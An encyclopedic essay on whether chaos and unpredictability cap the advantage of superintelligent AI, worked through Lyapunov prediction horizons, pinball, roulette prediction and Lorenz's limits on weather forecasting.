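# Chaos, randomness and luck as limits on what intelligence can achieve

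## What it means for unpredictability to limit intelligence

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence often assume that more intelligence brings more power, with no obvious point where the gains stop. Some writers reject that assumption because much of the world is unpredictable. Weather, markets and wars depend on details too small or too numerous for anyone to track. These writers argue that even a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) would do little better than people in such matters. Others reply that a capable agent need not predict a system that it can steer, avoid or rebuild.

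The idea that enough intelligence could foresee the whole future goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In 1814 he described an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and for which nothing would be uncertain. Laplace thought weather forecasts would one day be as exact as predictions of planetary orbits, as Halpern (2026) recounts in *The Fluttering Chaos of the Butterfly Effect*. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered the obstacle to such exact forecasts by accident in the early 1960s. He had programmed a simple set of equations for moving air, and typed some numbers from a printout back into the computer to run the program for longer. The printout had rounded the numbers, and this tiny discrepancy made the new forecast radically different from the old one.

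### The argument in steps

The sceptical argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody, however intelligent, can predict certain systems beyond some point.
2. Good results in those systems depend on predicting them.
3. So, past some level, extra intelligence stops improving results.

An early academic version of this argument is *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The paper links results to prediction almost by definition. It holds that the purpose of cognition is to predict the future and plan accordingly, so one agent is more intelligent than another if it predicts and plans better. On this account, anything in the world that limits prediction also limits intelligence. The paper concludes that the abilities of superintelligent machines may be "minimally, if at all,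 greater than current human capabilities".

The claim that unpredictability limits intelligence can mean several things. A *prediction limit* exists when no intelligence can forecast a given system beyond some point. A *performance limit* exists when no intelligence can achieve more than a certain result in a task. An *advantage limit* exists when a much smarter agent can beat a less smart one only by a small margin. Simple cases show that none of these limits implies another without further premises.

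Tic-tac-toe, an example the research group AI Impacts uses in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), has a performance limit and an advantage limit but no prediction limit. Nothing in the game is hard to foresee. Almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw, so a genius can do no better than draw against a competent ten-year-old.

An unstable system can sometimes be controlled without predicting its behavior far ahead. A cyclist can't say which way the front wheel will point a minute from now, but can stay upright by making small corrections, which require foreseeing only the next fraction of a second. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, credits this insight, which the Wright brothers had as bicycle mechanics, for their success in 1903. Their rival Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful, but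 his aircraft, which was designed to be inherently stable, fell into the Potomac. Engineers call this method of constant correction feedback control, and wherever it works, the premise that good results depend on prediction is too strong.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that human brains cannot be computers, because people get by in a world full of systems that nobody can model adequately. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) defends the computational view of the mind against them. Whoever is right about brains, people do survive and thrive among systems they cannot model, and this counts against the view that an unpredictable system defeats every agent in it.

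Inferring a limit on machines' advantage over people from a limit on performance requires evidence that people are already close to the ceiling. "Even an optimal reasoner would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent", according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and that would be true whether humans were just below the optimal reasoner or very far below. Small differences in foresight can also produce large differences in outcome, because success in a contest depends on being ahead of the opponent. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* concedes this near its end: a machine that sees stock prices five seconds ahead of its rivals can dominate trading, and a chess player who finds a better move only 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60–70% of games. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that superintelligent machines would be barely more capable than people.

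### Chaos and the prediction horizon

The best-understood source of prediction limits is chaos: the behaviour of a system with fixed rules in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. The rate of growth is the *Lyapunov exponent*, written λ. If two copies of a system start a small distance δ₀ apart, then after a time t the distance between them is roughly

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

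The inverse, 1/λ, is the *Lyapunov time*, which is how long an error takes to grow about 2.7-fold. Now suppose that a forecaster measures the starting state with an error of δ₀ and can tolerate an error of Δ. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches Δ. Setting δ₀ e^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the *prediction horizon*, in the form found in *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016):

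T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

In a chaotic system, the forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of the forecaster's initial precision. Consider a system with a Lyapunov time of two days and a forecaster whose starting error is a hundredth of the tolerable error. The horizon is 2 × ln 100, or about 9.2 days. Instruments ten times as precise extend it to 2 × ln 1,000, or about 13.8 days, a gain of 4.6 days. Each further tenfold improvement adds another 4.6 days, so a millionfold improvement adds less than a month. To forecast a year ahead, the forecaster would need a starting error about 10⁷⁹ times smaller than the tolerable error.

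*Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* describes the horizon's dependence on the two errors as logarithmically weak, so the horizon depends mostly on the Lyapunov exponent, λ. A tenfold gain in precision adds 4.6 hours to the horizon if the Lyapunov time is two hours, and 4.6 years if it is two years. Whether chaos hinders prediction in practice therefore depends on how the horizon compares with the time in which somebody has to make a decision.

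*Limits of the Technological Singularity* tests how far more precise measurement extends a forecast, using a simple rule that squares x and subtracts 1.9 every second. If x is a position in metres and the first measurement is off by one angstrom, a ten-billionth of a metre, the forecast holds for 49 seconds before it is out by more than half. A measurement a million times finer extends this to 74 seconds. Measuring to the Planck length, which the paper takes as the finest measurement physics permits, extends it to about two and a half minutes, 3.14 times the original. In one instance of the three-body problem, the motion of three objects under one another's gravity, the same improvement, by a factor of more than 10²⁵, extends the forecast from about half an hour to just under three hours. The limits at the Planck length apply to every observer, however intelligent.

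Physicists treat the formula as a first estimate. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) reports a common convention that meaningful prediction ends after two or three Lyapunov times. But errors grow only about 7-fold in two Lyapunov times and 20-fold in three, so the convention suits forecasters whose initial measurements are fairly crude. By comparison, the 49 seconds in the simple example are about 27 Lyapunov times. *Predictability* explains that λ is an average over the system's whole motion, although errors grow faster at some moments than at others, and that it strictly describes infinitesimal errors, whereas real ones have a definite size. In turbulence and other systems with many time scales, the horizon might have no relation to the Lyapunov exponent, according to *Predictability in Systems with Many Characteristic Times*.

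Some things stay predictable beyond the horizon. In the simple example, x always lies between −2 and 2, and a rough measurement establishes this as well as a precise one. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos limits what any intelligence can do, but they also accept that the statistics of chaotic motion are often predictable when the motion is not.

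*Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) argues that the prediction limit applies to every possible machine, regardless of scale, and that in general no agent with finite precision can work out how far ahead it can predict. This leaves open how much such an agent could achieve. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists finite measurement precision among the fundamental limits on prediction and control, but also notes that theoretical limits are often worst-case bounds and that approximate solutions often perform well in practice.

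### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Chaotic systems follow fixed rules, but their outcomes can still be uncertain to an observer. Uncertainty is *epistemic* if better data, models or reasoning could remove it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty, also called irreducible error, remains for a given observer however well that observer reasons.

The words "for a given observer" matter, as a coin toss shows. Someone who bets on heads before the toss knows nothing about how the coin will fly, so the uncertainty is aleatoric for them, and no amount of intelligence will improve on even odds. An observer who films the toss with a high-speed camera may be able to do better. Suppose the coin spins twenty times a second and someone catches it after half a second, when it has made ten turns. An observer who knew the flight time and measured the spin rate to within 1% could calculate the final angle to within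 a tenth of a turn, which is usually enough to call the face. For this observer, most of the uncertainty is epistemic. If the coin bounces on a table, the task becomes much harder, because each bounce magnifies the remaining error.

The camera's computer would have its advantage over the bettor even if the bettor were a superintelligence and the computer quite stupid, because the advantage comes from measurement. A claim of irreducible error is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which measurements the observer may make, and an error that is irreducible given today's data may shrink when someone installs a better sensor. Chaos limits this improvement. Better sensors extend the prediction horizon, but only at the logarithmic rate, and past the horizon a system with no randomness in its rules is effectively random to anyone with real instruments.

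More data does not always help either. Antipov (2026), in *У ИИ действительно нет пределов?* ("Does AI really have no limits?"), reports on mathematicians who built systems to defeat algorithms that learn a system's behaviour from observations. In some of these systems, two different mechanisms produce almost the same data and then lead to opposite outcomes. In extreme cases, the algorithm's accuracy is no better than a coin flip, however many observations it receives. Because the mathematicians designed these systems to make the algorithms fail, the result shows that such cases can exist but not how often they occur in nature.

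### Who holds the view

One of the best-known statements of this idea appears in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The essay lists "intrinsic complexity" among five things that restrict what intelligence can do, along with factors such as the slow pace of experiments and the lack of data. It argues that even an incredibly powerful AI could predict a chaotic system such as the three-body problem only marginally further ahead than people and computers can today, at least in the general case. A footnote explains that this is because errors grow exponentially.

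Amodei does not argue for an advantage limit, and calls it implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He stresses the complexity of biology but predicts enormous gains there, which he expects to come from discoveries such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR that let scientists intervene precisely in systems they cannot fully model. Elsewhere he likens the economy to a chaotic system that has to be managed in a mostly decentralised way, but he notes an objection from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that companies such as Walmart and Uber are starting to have enough centralised knowledge to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could. If Brynjolfsson is right, some of the economy's seemingly irreducible complexity was due to missing data.

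François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring machine abilities and wrote *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), argues for a limit that doesn't depend on chaos. In posts from March 2026, which Noah Smith quotes in a 2026 essay on the economics blog Noahpinion, Chollet describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio" with an optimality bound. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since at some point the ball is so round that further improvement is marginal. He grants that smart people are not quite at the bound and that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, but thinks people can get most of these from external tools. If he is right that learning from evidence has a performance limit and that humans are near it, there would also be an advantage limit.

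Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, objects that any such bound is relative to a class of problems. Part of the argument relies on the "No Free Lunch" theorem that no algorithm is best at all possible problems. This is weak support, because the theorem counts every conceivable problem, including ones without any regularities, which may never arise in the real world. Towell's example of AlphaFold is better. This AI system predicts the shapes of proteins, which depend on many interactions at once, and scientists with supercomputers had failed at the task for decades. They couldn't hold all those interactions in mind together, and notebooks and databases did not make up for that. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is an external tool that people built. But then the advantage limit would apply only to people who have AI of their own, which is a much narrower claim than it first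 appears.

The investor Clifford Sosin comes closer to the argument from unpredictability in the essay "Maybe Intelligence Ain't All That" (2026). Sosin argues that reasoning fills the space between facts that people already know. *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality*, by Sébastien, summarises the essay as saying that this works superbly in coding or mathematics, where the rules are consistent. In biology, materials or economies, somebody has to run the experiment, so discovery can go only as fast as the trials. Sosin still expects AI to have effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. The argument has more force against an AI that only thinks than against one that designs and directs experiments, as Amodei imagines AI doing in biology, although such an AI would still have to wait for the results.

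Mukunda similarly holds that intelligence is useful where feedback is fast and clear, and counts weather forecasting among its successes. Forecasting can succeed even though weather is the standard example of chaos, because intelligence can help a great deal within a field's prediction horizon and hardly at all beyond it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) claims more generally that reasoning in real-world domains meets diminishing returns because reliable information is limited. It draws on the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect irreducible error to keep AI from meaningfully outperforming trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

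Smith thinks humans may already have been close to the point of diminishing returns, in part due to chaos. AI could still transform the economy, in Smith's view, partly because companies can run so many copies of it. However, the essay also suggests that machines may be able to exploit regularities too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain, which Smith calls "cloud laws". Researchers spent decades looking for simple laws of human language and found little, and then language models learned to write like people without anyone discovering such laws. Smith suggests that economics, plasma and turbulent air, among others, may have similar regularities.

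If cloud laws are common, much of what people now attribute to chance is epistemic uncertainty that AI could remove. The language example supports a slightly different claim, because a model that writes convincing English has learned what people tend to say but cannot predict what a particular person will say next Tuesday. Similarly, a machine might learn the statistics of turbulent air, or how the air responds to a push, far better than any human has, but its forecasts of individual gusts might still fail after the same short time.

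## Pinball and roulette: predicting a bouncing ball

Pinball is a convenient small-scale test of the sceptical argument. The ball obeys laws simple enough to work through by hand, and people have competed at the game for decades, so we can compare a limit on prediction with what players achieve. A player launches a steel ball onto a sloping board, where it bounces among bumpers and scores points by hitting targets. The player uses two small bats near the bottom, called flippers, to knock the ball back up the board, and loses the ball if it rolls between them.

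### Twelve bounces

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) simplifies the game to three round disks near the top of the board. The disks have radius R and stand at the corners of an equilateral triangle, with a gap of L between each pair. The board is flat and frictionless, so the ball travels in a straight line at constant speed until it hits a disk, then bounces off at the same angle at which it arrived. The player controls only the launch and tries to keep the ball among the disks for as many bounces as possible.

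The calculation follows two balls whose launches are almost identical:

1. The first ball approaches a disk along a line that misses the disk's centre by a distance b. It strikes the surface at an angle θ from head-on, where b = R sin θ.
2. The second ball travels parallel to the first, a tiny distance db to one side. It therefore strikes at a slightly different angle, and the difference dθ satisfies db = R cos θ dθ.
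3. Because the surface is curved, the two balls leave in different directions. The bounce doubles the difference in angle, to 2dθ.
4. The next disk is at least L away. By the time the balls reach it, they are at least 2L dθ apart, which equals 2L db / (R cos θ). Since cos θ is never more than 1, this is at least 2L/R times the original distance.

Every later bounce multiplies the distance again, so after N bounces

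db_N ≥ (2L/R)^N db₀

Heninger takes R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, which makes the error grow at least fivefold per bounce. An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres across. A launch error of that size would grow by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, over 12 bounces, reaching 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit a disk dead centre would miss it completely.

The factor of five is a minimum. If a ball strikes 60 degrees from head-on, the error is multiplied by ten, because cos θ is then one half. Heninger also ignores any error in the ball's velocity and leaves out the original distance between the two paths, which adds to the new one. *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (Albrecht and Phillips, 2012) includes that distance in a very similar formula for colliding billiard balls. That formula gives a factor of six for Heninger's disks and shortens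 the forecast from 12 bounces to 11.

Better equipment helps very little. A launcher accurate to a millimetre gives about two predictable bounces, and one accurate to a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) gives about six. Improving the accuracy another ten-thousandfold, to the width of an atom, adds only about six more. The number of predictable bounces grows with the logarithm of the accuracy, just as the prediction horizon does when measured in time. Heninger accepts that a superintelligence might beat people at forecasting what happens after eight bounces, if it could design sharper cameras or machine the parts more precisely, but expects that it too would be unable to predict many more.

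Much longer runs of bounces are possible. A ball sent exactly along the line between the centres of two disks would bounce back and forth between them forever. Bianchi, Firrotta and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional chaos I*, calculated what happens to a particle fired at three disks from different positions and in different directions. Some launches keep the particle among the disks for a great many bounces, but nearly identical launches let it escape quickly, and this mixture of long and short runs recurs at ever smaller scales. A lucky launch could therefore last for 50 bounces, but nobody can pick one out on purpose.

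Heninger's appendix explains why quantum mechanics doesn't make the ball predictable, even though its equations fix exactly how the wave that describes the ball will evolve. Suppose the wave starts out as narrow as Heisenberg's uncertainty principle allows, given that a more definite position means a less definite velocity. The centre of the wave follows the path of an ordinary ball, but its width grows with each bounce at the same rate as the distance between two neighbouring balls. After 12 bounces the wave is several centimetres wide, and after one or two more it covers the whole machine. The equations then give some probability of finding the ball almost anywhere, but they don't determine where an observer will see it.

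Physics allows a ball's position to be known more precisely than the width of an atom, which Heninger treats as the limit. A steel ball contains roughly 10²⁴ atoms, and its position is an average over all of them, which can be far more definite than the position of any one. Albrecht and Phillips put the smallest possible quantum spread for a billiard ball at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, two million times narrower than an atom. Their formula limits prediction to about 20 bounces off Heninger's disks, assuming an 80-gram ball that moves at a metre per second. To predict that many, a forecaster would also have to know the shape of every disk to the same precision, while heat kept the disks' atoms moving. The correction makes little difference to Heninger's argument, because a precision millions of times finer than an atom adds fewer than ten bounces.

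The layout of the obstacles can matter more to a prediction than how precisely the ball is measured. In the ordinary game of billiards that Albrecht and Phillips consider, the balls travel about a metre between collisions, so an error in a ball's predicted path grows roughly 70-fold with each collision. After eight collisions, quantum uncertainty makes the balls' paths unpredictable.

### From predicting to playing

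In the game with three disks, the limit on prediction also limits performance. The player acts only once, so a player who cannot predict the thirteenth bounce cannot arrange it either. Heninger concludes much more broadly that in pinball and other chaotic systems, without prediction "you cannot plan a strategy that allows you to perform consistently well".

Heninger describes how good pinball players perform consistently well. They catch the ball with a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores a lot of points and returns the ball to the flippers. They keep it away from the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic. In the Dallas Observer's *Roger Sharpe Made History for Tilting New York’s Infamous Ban on Pinball*, the player Roger Sharpe recalls watching a fellow student eat a hamburger and fries in the middle of a game. The student could do this by "cradling" the ball, or holding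 it still on a raised flipper.

Cradling the ball wipes out the accumulated error. However unpredictable the ball was on its way down, the player now knows where it is and that it isn't moving. The player then has to predict only a single shot up a ramp, with no bounces off round disks, before catching the ball and starting again.

Suppose that a player has a 5% risk of losing the ball on each shot, so the ball lasts for 20 shots on average. If the player cuts the risk to 1%, it will last for 100, and at 0.1% it will last for 1,000. Halving the risk doubles the average number of shots, whereas doubling the number of predictable bounces from 12 to 24 would require a launcher 244 million times more precise.

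Pinball's history allows a rough comparison of the game with and without flippers, which manufacturers added only in 1948. Los Angeles had banned pinball in 1939 as a form of gambling. In *Cossack v. City of Los Angeles* (1974), the Supreme Court of California accepted a lower court's finding that pinball had been predominantly a game of chance before flippers and was predominantly a game of skill after them. Flippers gave the player repeated chances to act, although they made the ball's path among the bumpers no easier to calculate. A dissenting judge pointed out that the change was not absolute, since players had always been able to nudge the machine and vary the speed of the launch.

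Other courts disagreed about flippers. The Supreme Court of Nebraska held in 1953 that a flipper machine was still mainly a game of chance. A tax ruling published by the California Office of Tax Appeals (2022) quotes another judgment that reached the same conclusion for the general public, on the grounds that most customers would never practice long enough to overcome chance. That reasoning supports the case for skill, because if practice can overcome chance, experts can do better than novices despite the chaos on the board.

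Sharpe's own demonstration is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. In 1976 he called a shot in front of a New York City Council committee and then made it. One shot shows little about consistency, and RePlay Magazine notes that the council lifted the city's pinball ban to raise revenue, not because Sharpe had proved that pinball was a game of skill.

### Branwen's reply

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI and statistics, objects that Heninger draws a conclusion about players from a proof about a ball with no player. The calculation includes neither flippers nor a score, so it sets no limit on how many points a human or machine can get. Branwen adds that the number 12 is irrelevant to the argument, because Heninger could have drawn the same conclusion from 120 bounces or 1,200.

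The second point goes slightly too far. The horizon matters to a player who can act, because it determines how soon they have to act again. Being able to predict twelve bounces is plenty for someone who can intervene after three. If errors grew so fast that nobody could predict even the next bounce, a flipper would be much less useful. But the horizon only determines how quickly the player must act, and doesn't cap the score.

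Branwen claims more generally that speed, foresight and force can substitute for one another. An agent whose feedback control is fast enough can manage with poor forecasts and weak pushes. Engineers use this principle to control systems that are much harder to control than a pinball table. The principle suggests that a machine could have a considerable advantage over a human expert at pinball. Albrecht and Phillips use an estimate that human nerves time a movement only to within about a millisecond, during which a ball moving at a metre per second travels a millimetre. An electronic controller could time its flippers more finely and would never get tired. Neither player could foresee a twentieth bounce among the disks, but the machine might lose the ball far less often.

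It is less clear how long the best human players can keep going. Branwen has claimed that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, limited mainly by fatigue. The nearest official record, Guinness World Records' *Longest marathon playing pinball*, is 62 hours and 21 minutes, set by Andrew Robishaw in Florida in September 2023. That record is for total playing time, regardless of how many balls were lost, so it shows that people can play for days but not that they can do so without losing a ball.

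Tournament organisers provide better evidence. The *Director Guide* of the Professional & Amateur Pinball Association (PAPA) treats long games as a practical problem, because other competitors are waiting. On a Spider-Man machine, for instance, games tend to run long because most shots return the ball safely to the flippers, so the guide suggests removing a post in the centre of the board. For machines in general, it recommends making the slingshots (the kickers just above the flippers) more sensitive, so that the ball moves sideways more and players lose it sooner. Organisers of these tournaments have to make the machines harder because chaos alone doesn't end games quickly enough.

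The essay *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* makes a related objection, that arguments from chaos tend to prove too much because they would count equally against human planners. It accepts that chaos sets some limits, but argues that the hard part is showing that people have already used all the predictable structure in the world, leaving none for a smarter agent to find. In pinball, that structure includes the ramps, and we can't tell from Heninger's disks how much more a player could do with the ramps.

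An agent might also ignore the intended game. Branwen's list *Hacking Pinball High Scores* gives dozens of ways to get a high score, or the appearance of one. A cheat could steer the ball from outside with magnets, thread nylon across the board as an invisible barrier, reprogram the machine or bribe its owner to edit the table of scores. The list is meant to show how little follows from the claim that bouncing balls are chaotic. But many of the entries are fraud and would fail against a careful judge. They replace the problem of predicting a ball with the problem of getting access to a machine and deceiving the people who guard it. That problem may be easier or harder, but its difficulty doesn't depend on how errors grow as a ball bounces between three disks.

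### What avoiding chaos costs

Heninger's position is stronger than some of these replies imply. The prediction horizon is real, and an agent has to give something up to get around it. A pinball player who stays on the safe ramps misses any points among the bumpers. Heninger describes the result as a pretty boring game, and suspects that designers made some ramps release extra balls to bring the chaos back.

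On the machine *Bram Stoker's Dracula*, there is no safe route because the launch sends the ball straight into a group of bumpers, and the player can't control what happens next. PAPA reports that people disagree about whether organisers should compensate for this by returning a ball that drains at once. Some think they should, so that talent decides the result. Others answer that pinball is random by design and that recovering from bad luck is part of the skill.

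Some unpredictability remains even close to the flippers. As a ball rolls from its guide rail onto a flipper, it sometimes makes a tiny hop, which can turn a successful shot into a lost ball. The hop varies, so players cannot learn to allow for it. It affects shots taken while the ball is still rolling in, but not those taken after the player has cradled it. The handbook's remedy is to move the rail or cover it with a smoother one, which only someone who controls the machine can do.

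Players can also influence the ball in the chaotic region by shaking the machine, which the handbook describes as a critical skill. If they shove too hard, a hanging weight detects it and ends play on that ball. Their control in this region therefore depends partly on the physics of bouncing and partly on where the organisers set the weight.

### Roulette

In roulette the bettor cannot touch the ball, so any advantage must come from prediction. The croupier spins a wheel with numbered pockets and sends a ball round the fixed track above it in the opposite direction. The ball slows, drops towards the wheel, hits metal deflectors and bounces among the ridges between the pockets until it settles in one. A European wheel has 37 pockets, and a winning bet on a single number pays 35 to 1. Someone who bets at random loses 2.7% of their stake on average.

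The French mathematician Henri Poincaré used a similar wheel to illustrate how a tiny difference in starting speed can change the outcome. He assumed that nobody could measure the speed well enough to profit. But casinos traditionally accept bets for a while after the ball starts moving, which gives an observer time to measure its speed.

Small and Tse (2012), in *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, worked out how to use that time. The ball stays against the outer rim as long as it is moving fast enough. On a level wheel it always leaves the rim at the same angular speed, √((g/r) tan α), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, r is the ball's distance from the centre and α is the slope of the track. If the ball starts with an angular speed ω and slows at a steady rate a, it leaves the rim after a time

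t = (ω − √((g/r) tan α)) / a

A harder throw only delays the moment when the ball leaves the rim. From there, the ball takes the same path down to the deflectors each time. An observer who has measured the ball and the wheel can therefore calculate which part of the wheel will be underneath when the ball arrives.

Up to that point, the motion is not chaotic. Small and Tse found that errors in the initial measurements affect the forecast only linearly or quadratically, so a slightly wrong measurement gives a slightly wrong answer. Errors can start to grow exponentially, as they do in pinball, only when the ball hits the deflectors and ridges. Small and Tse treat everything after that as random scatter. Their method requires only that the scatter be small enough for the ball to land in one part of the wheel more often than in others.

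A roulette bet spread over 18 of the 37 numbers wins 48.6% of the time by chance and breaks even at 50%. A bettor who can predict the ball therefore needs to raise that win rate by less than one and a half percentage points to turn a steady loss into a profit.

Small and Tse first tried the method by hand, pressing a button whenever the ball or the wheel passed a fixed point. They predicted the correct half of the wheel in 13 of 22 spins, which corresponds to an expected return of 18%. This is weak evidence, because two fewer correct predictions would have reduced the return to zero. Small and Tse put the probability of doing this well by luck at under 15%, but random guessing would get 13 or more right in about 22% of such runs. They also predicted the exact pocket on three of the spins, which is stronger evidence, since luck alone would produce three or more such hits only about 2% of the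 time.

They then mounted a camera above a level, casino-grade wheel, took about 90 pictures a second and used a computer to make the forecasts. Over 700 spins, the ball landed in the predicted pocket more often than chance would explain, and unusually rarely in the pocket about a quarter of a turn before that. But for 30 of the 37 positions relative to the forecast, the results were within the range that chance produces 90% of the time, so most of the uncertainty about the final pocket remained.

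A slightly tilted wheel is much easier to beat, because the ball tends to leave the rim on one side. The mathematician Edward Thorp worked on the problem with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In 1969 Thorp reported that a tilt of 0.2 degrees was enough and that about a third of the Las Vegas wheels he studied were suitable. He claimed an expected return of 15%, or 44% with a pocket-sized computer. In the late 1970s a group that included the physicists Doyne Farmer and Norman Packard took a computer hidden in a shoe into casinos on the Las Vegas Strip. In 2004 police arrested three gamblers who had won £1.3 million at the Ritz Casino in London, apparently with a laser scanner and mobile phones. The authorities decided that the gamblers had broken no law and let them keep the money.

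Casinos were taking countermeasures against prediction long before computers. In one version of a famous story, an English mechanic named Jagger took six assistants to Monte Carlo in 1873 and recorded results for five weeks, until he knew which numbers came up unusually often on each wheel. The casino moved the wheels to different tables, but Jagger learned to recognise them by their markings. The casino finally beat him by rearranging the partitions between the pockets. Better engineering has since removed much of this bias, but Thorp noticed that it also makes wheels move more regularly, which helps anyone using physics to predict the ball.

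Small and Tse consider the profit margin slim and their results mostly good news for casinos. Slight changes to the wheel's friction or level, or to the force and spin with which the croupier throws the ball, would probably reduce the advantage. A casino can also stop taking bets before the croupier releases the ball. The bettor then can't measure the ball's motion before betting, and on a well-balanced wheel goes back to losing 2.7% of each stake on average, however intelligent they are.

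## Weather forecasting

Launching a pinball more precisely always makes its path predictable for longer, though each tenfold improvement in precision adds only a few bounces. Weather forecasts may have a fixed limit. In 1969 Lorenz argued that forecasts of the atmosphere fail after a certain time, however small the error in the first measurement. If he was right, a superintelligence with almost perfect instruments could forecast the weather only a few days further ahead than national weather services do now.

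### Lorenz's two models

Lorenz is better known for a simpler model, which he published in 1963 in *Deterministic nonperiodic flow*. It has three variables. One of them, x, describes how fast a layer of fluid overturns above a source of heat, while y and z describe temperature differences within the layer. With the usual constants, they change according to

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

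dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The solutions never settle down or repeat. The system is chaotic, with a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.9 per unit of the model's time. Each tenfold improvement in the initial measurement therefore extends the forecast by about 2.5 units, however precise the measurement already is. A forecaster with good enough instruments could predict this system as far ahead as they liked.

The atmosphere moves on many scales at once, which three variables can't represent. A cyclone a thousand kilometres across contains clouds, which contain turbulent eddies. Palmer (2024) explains in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* that Lorenz's 1969 model dealt with how these scales affect one another. Errors in a cyclone's position and strength double about every three days. Errors in its clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies faster still. An error in a few eddies therefore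 spoils the forecast of their cloud first and of the whole cyclone later.

Palmer illustrates the consequence with a sum. The best global weather models divide the air into boxes about 10 km wide and treat the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose that such a model, given perfect observations, can forecast cyclones seven days ahead. A bigger computer then allows boxes half as wide. If errors at the newly visible scale grow twice as fast, the smaller boxes add only half of seven days to the forecast. The next halving adds a quarter of seven days, and so on:

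T = 7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 14 days

After ten halvings the boxes are about ten metres wide, and the forecast is within ten minutes of the 14-day limit. Lorenz wrote, in a passage Palmer quotes, that the time "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". With values that roughly matched the Earth's atmosphere, the 1969 model gave a horizon of about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for cyclones and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

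### Whether the real atmosphere behaves this way

The terms in Palmer's sum shrink only if small eddies change faster than large ones, which depends on how the wind's energy is distributed across eddy sizes. Smaller eddies have a larger wavenumber, k. If the energy at wavenumber k is proportional to k^(−p), the time an eddy takes to turn over is proportional to k^((p−3)/2). In ordinary three-dimensional turbulence p is 5/3, so halving an eddy's size multiplies its turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. The sum 1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + … is about 2.7, so the horizon is finite. If p is 3, all the terms are equal and the sum grows without limit, so more precise measurements can always extend the forecast, as they can for pinball.

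According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's model is that it combines equations for two-dimensional flow with p = 5/3 even at the scale of whole weather systems. Selz and Craig (2026) note in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that in the real atmosphere p is close to 3 at large scales and changes to 5/3 at around 400 km. Errors may therefore grow quickly at the scale of clouds and more slowly once they reach the size of a storm system.

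In *The real butterfly effect*, Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) considered it an open question whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow, imply a finite forecast horizon, but they found evidence for one in simulated atmospheres and operational forecasts. This horizon applies to disturbances that are small compared with a weather system but much larger than the scale at which the air's viscosity smooths out motion. Below that scale, eddies get no smaller or faster, so better measurements could in principle keep extending the forecast, but probably only by seconds for each tenfold improvement.

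Palmer linked the mathematical question to a Millennium Prize problem, which asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations always have smooth solutions. In November 2026 the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved, with a great deal of help from AI, that they do not, because speeds in the fluid can become infinite. The evidence for a finite horizon in ordinary weather still comes mainly from simulations, because a breakdown in a specially chosen flow does not establish one.

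Other critics accept the theory but doubt its practical importance. *Butterfly effects*, a letter in Physics Today about Palmer's article, concludes that no butterfly in Brazil can cause a tornado in Texas, because friction between molecules dominates at the scale of a butterfly. Clouds remain a source of error. But Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined detailed simulations of two winter storms and found that the starting errors were greatest at the longest wavelengths, so forecasts may often fail because of ordinary mistakes about large weather patterns. Selz and Craig cite an estimate, consistent with both views, that the small scales become the main problem only when starting errors fall to about a tenth of their present size.

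### Estimating the horizon

Lorenz (1975) pointed out that the theory implies that forecasts eventually fail, but not how soon. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week limit to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, though people often credit Lorenz with it. Charney and colleagues found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere.

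*What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives a much more detailed estimate. It uses twin simulations, which run the same model several times from slightly different starting weather and track how the runs drift apart. Because every run uses the same model, flaws in the model can't cause the differences. Predictability is gone once the runs differ from one another as much as randomly chosen examples of weather for that time of year do.

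The team used the 9-kilometre model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts to run ten 20-day simulations from each of six dates. In one set of runs, the starting states differed by about the possible error in today's best estimates of the atmosphere, and after 10–12 days the runs differed from one another as much as randomly chosen weather states. In the other set, the starting differences were a tenth as large, and the runs took 14–15 days to diverge that far.

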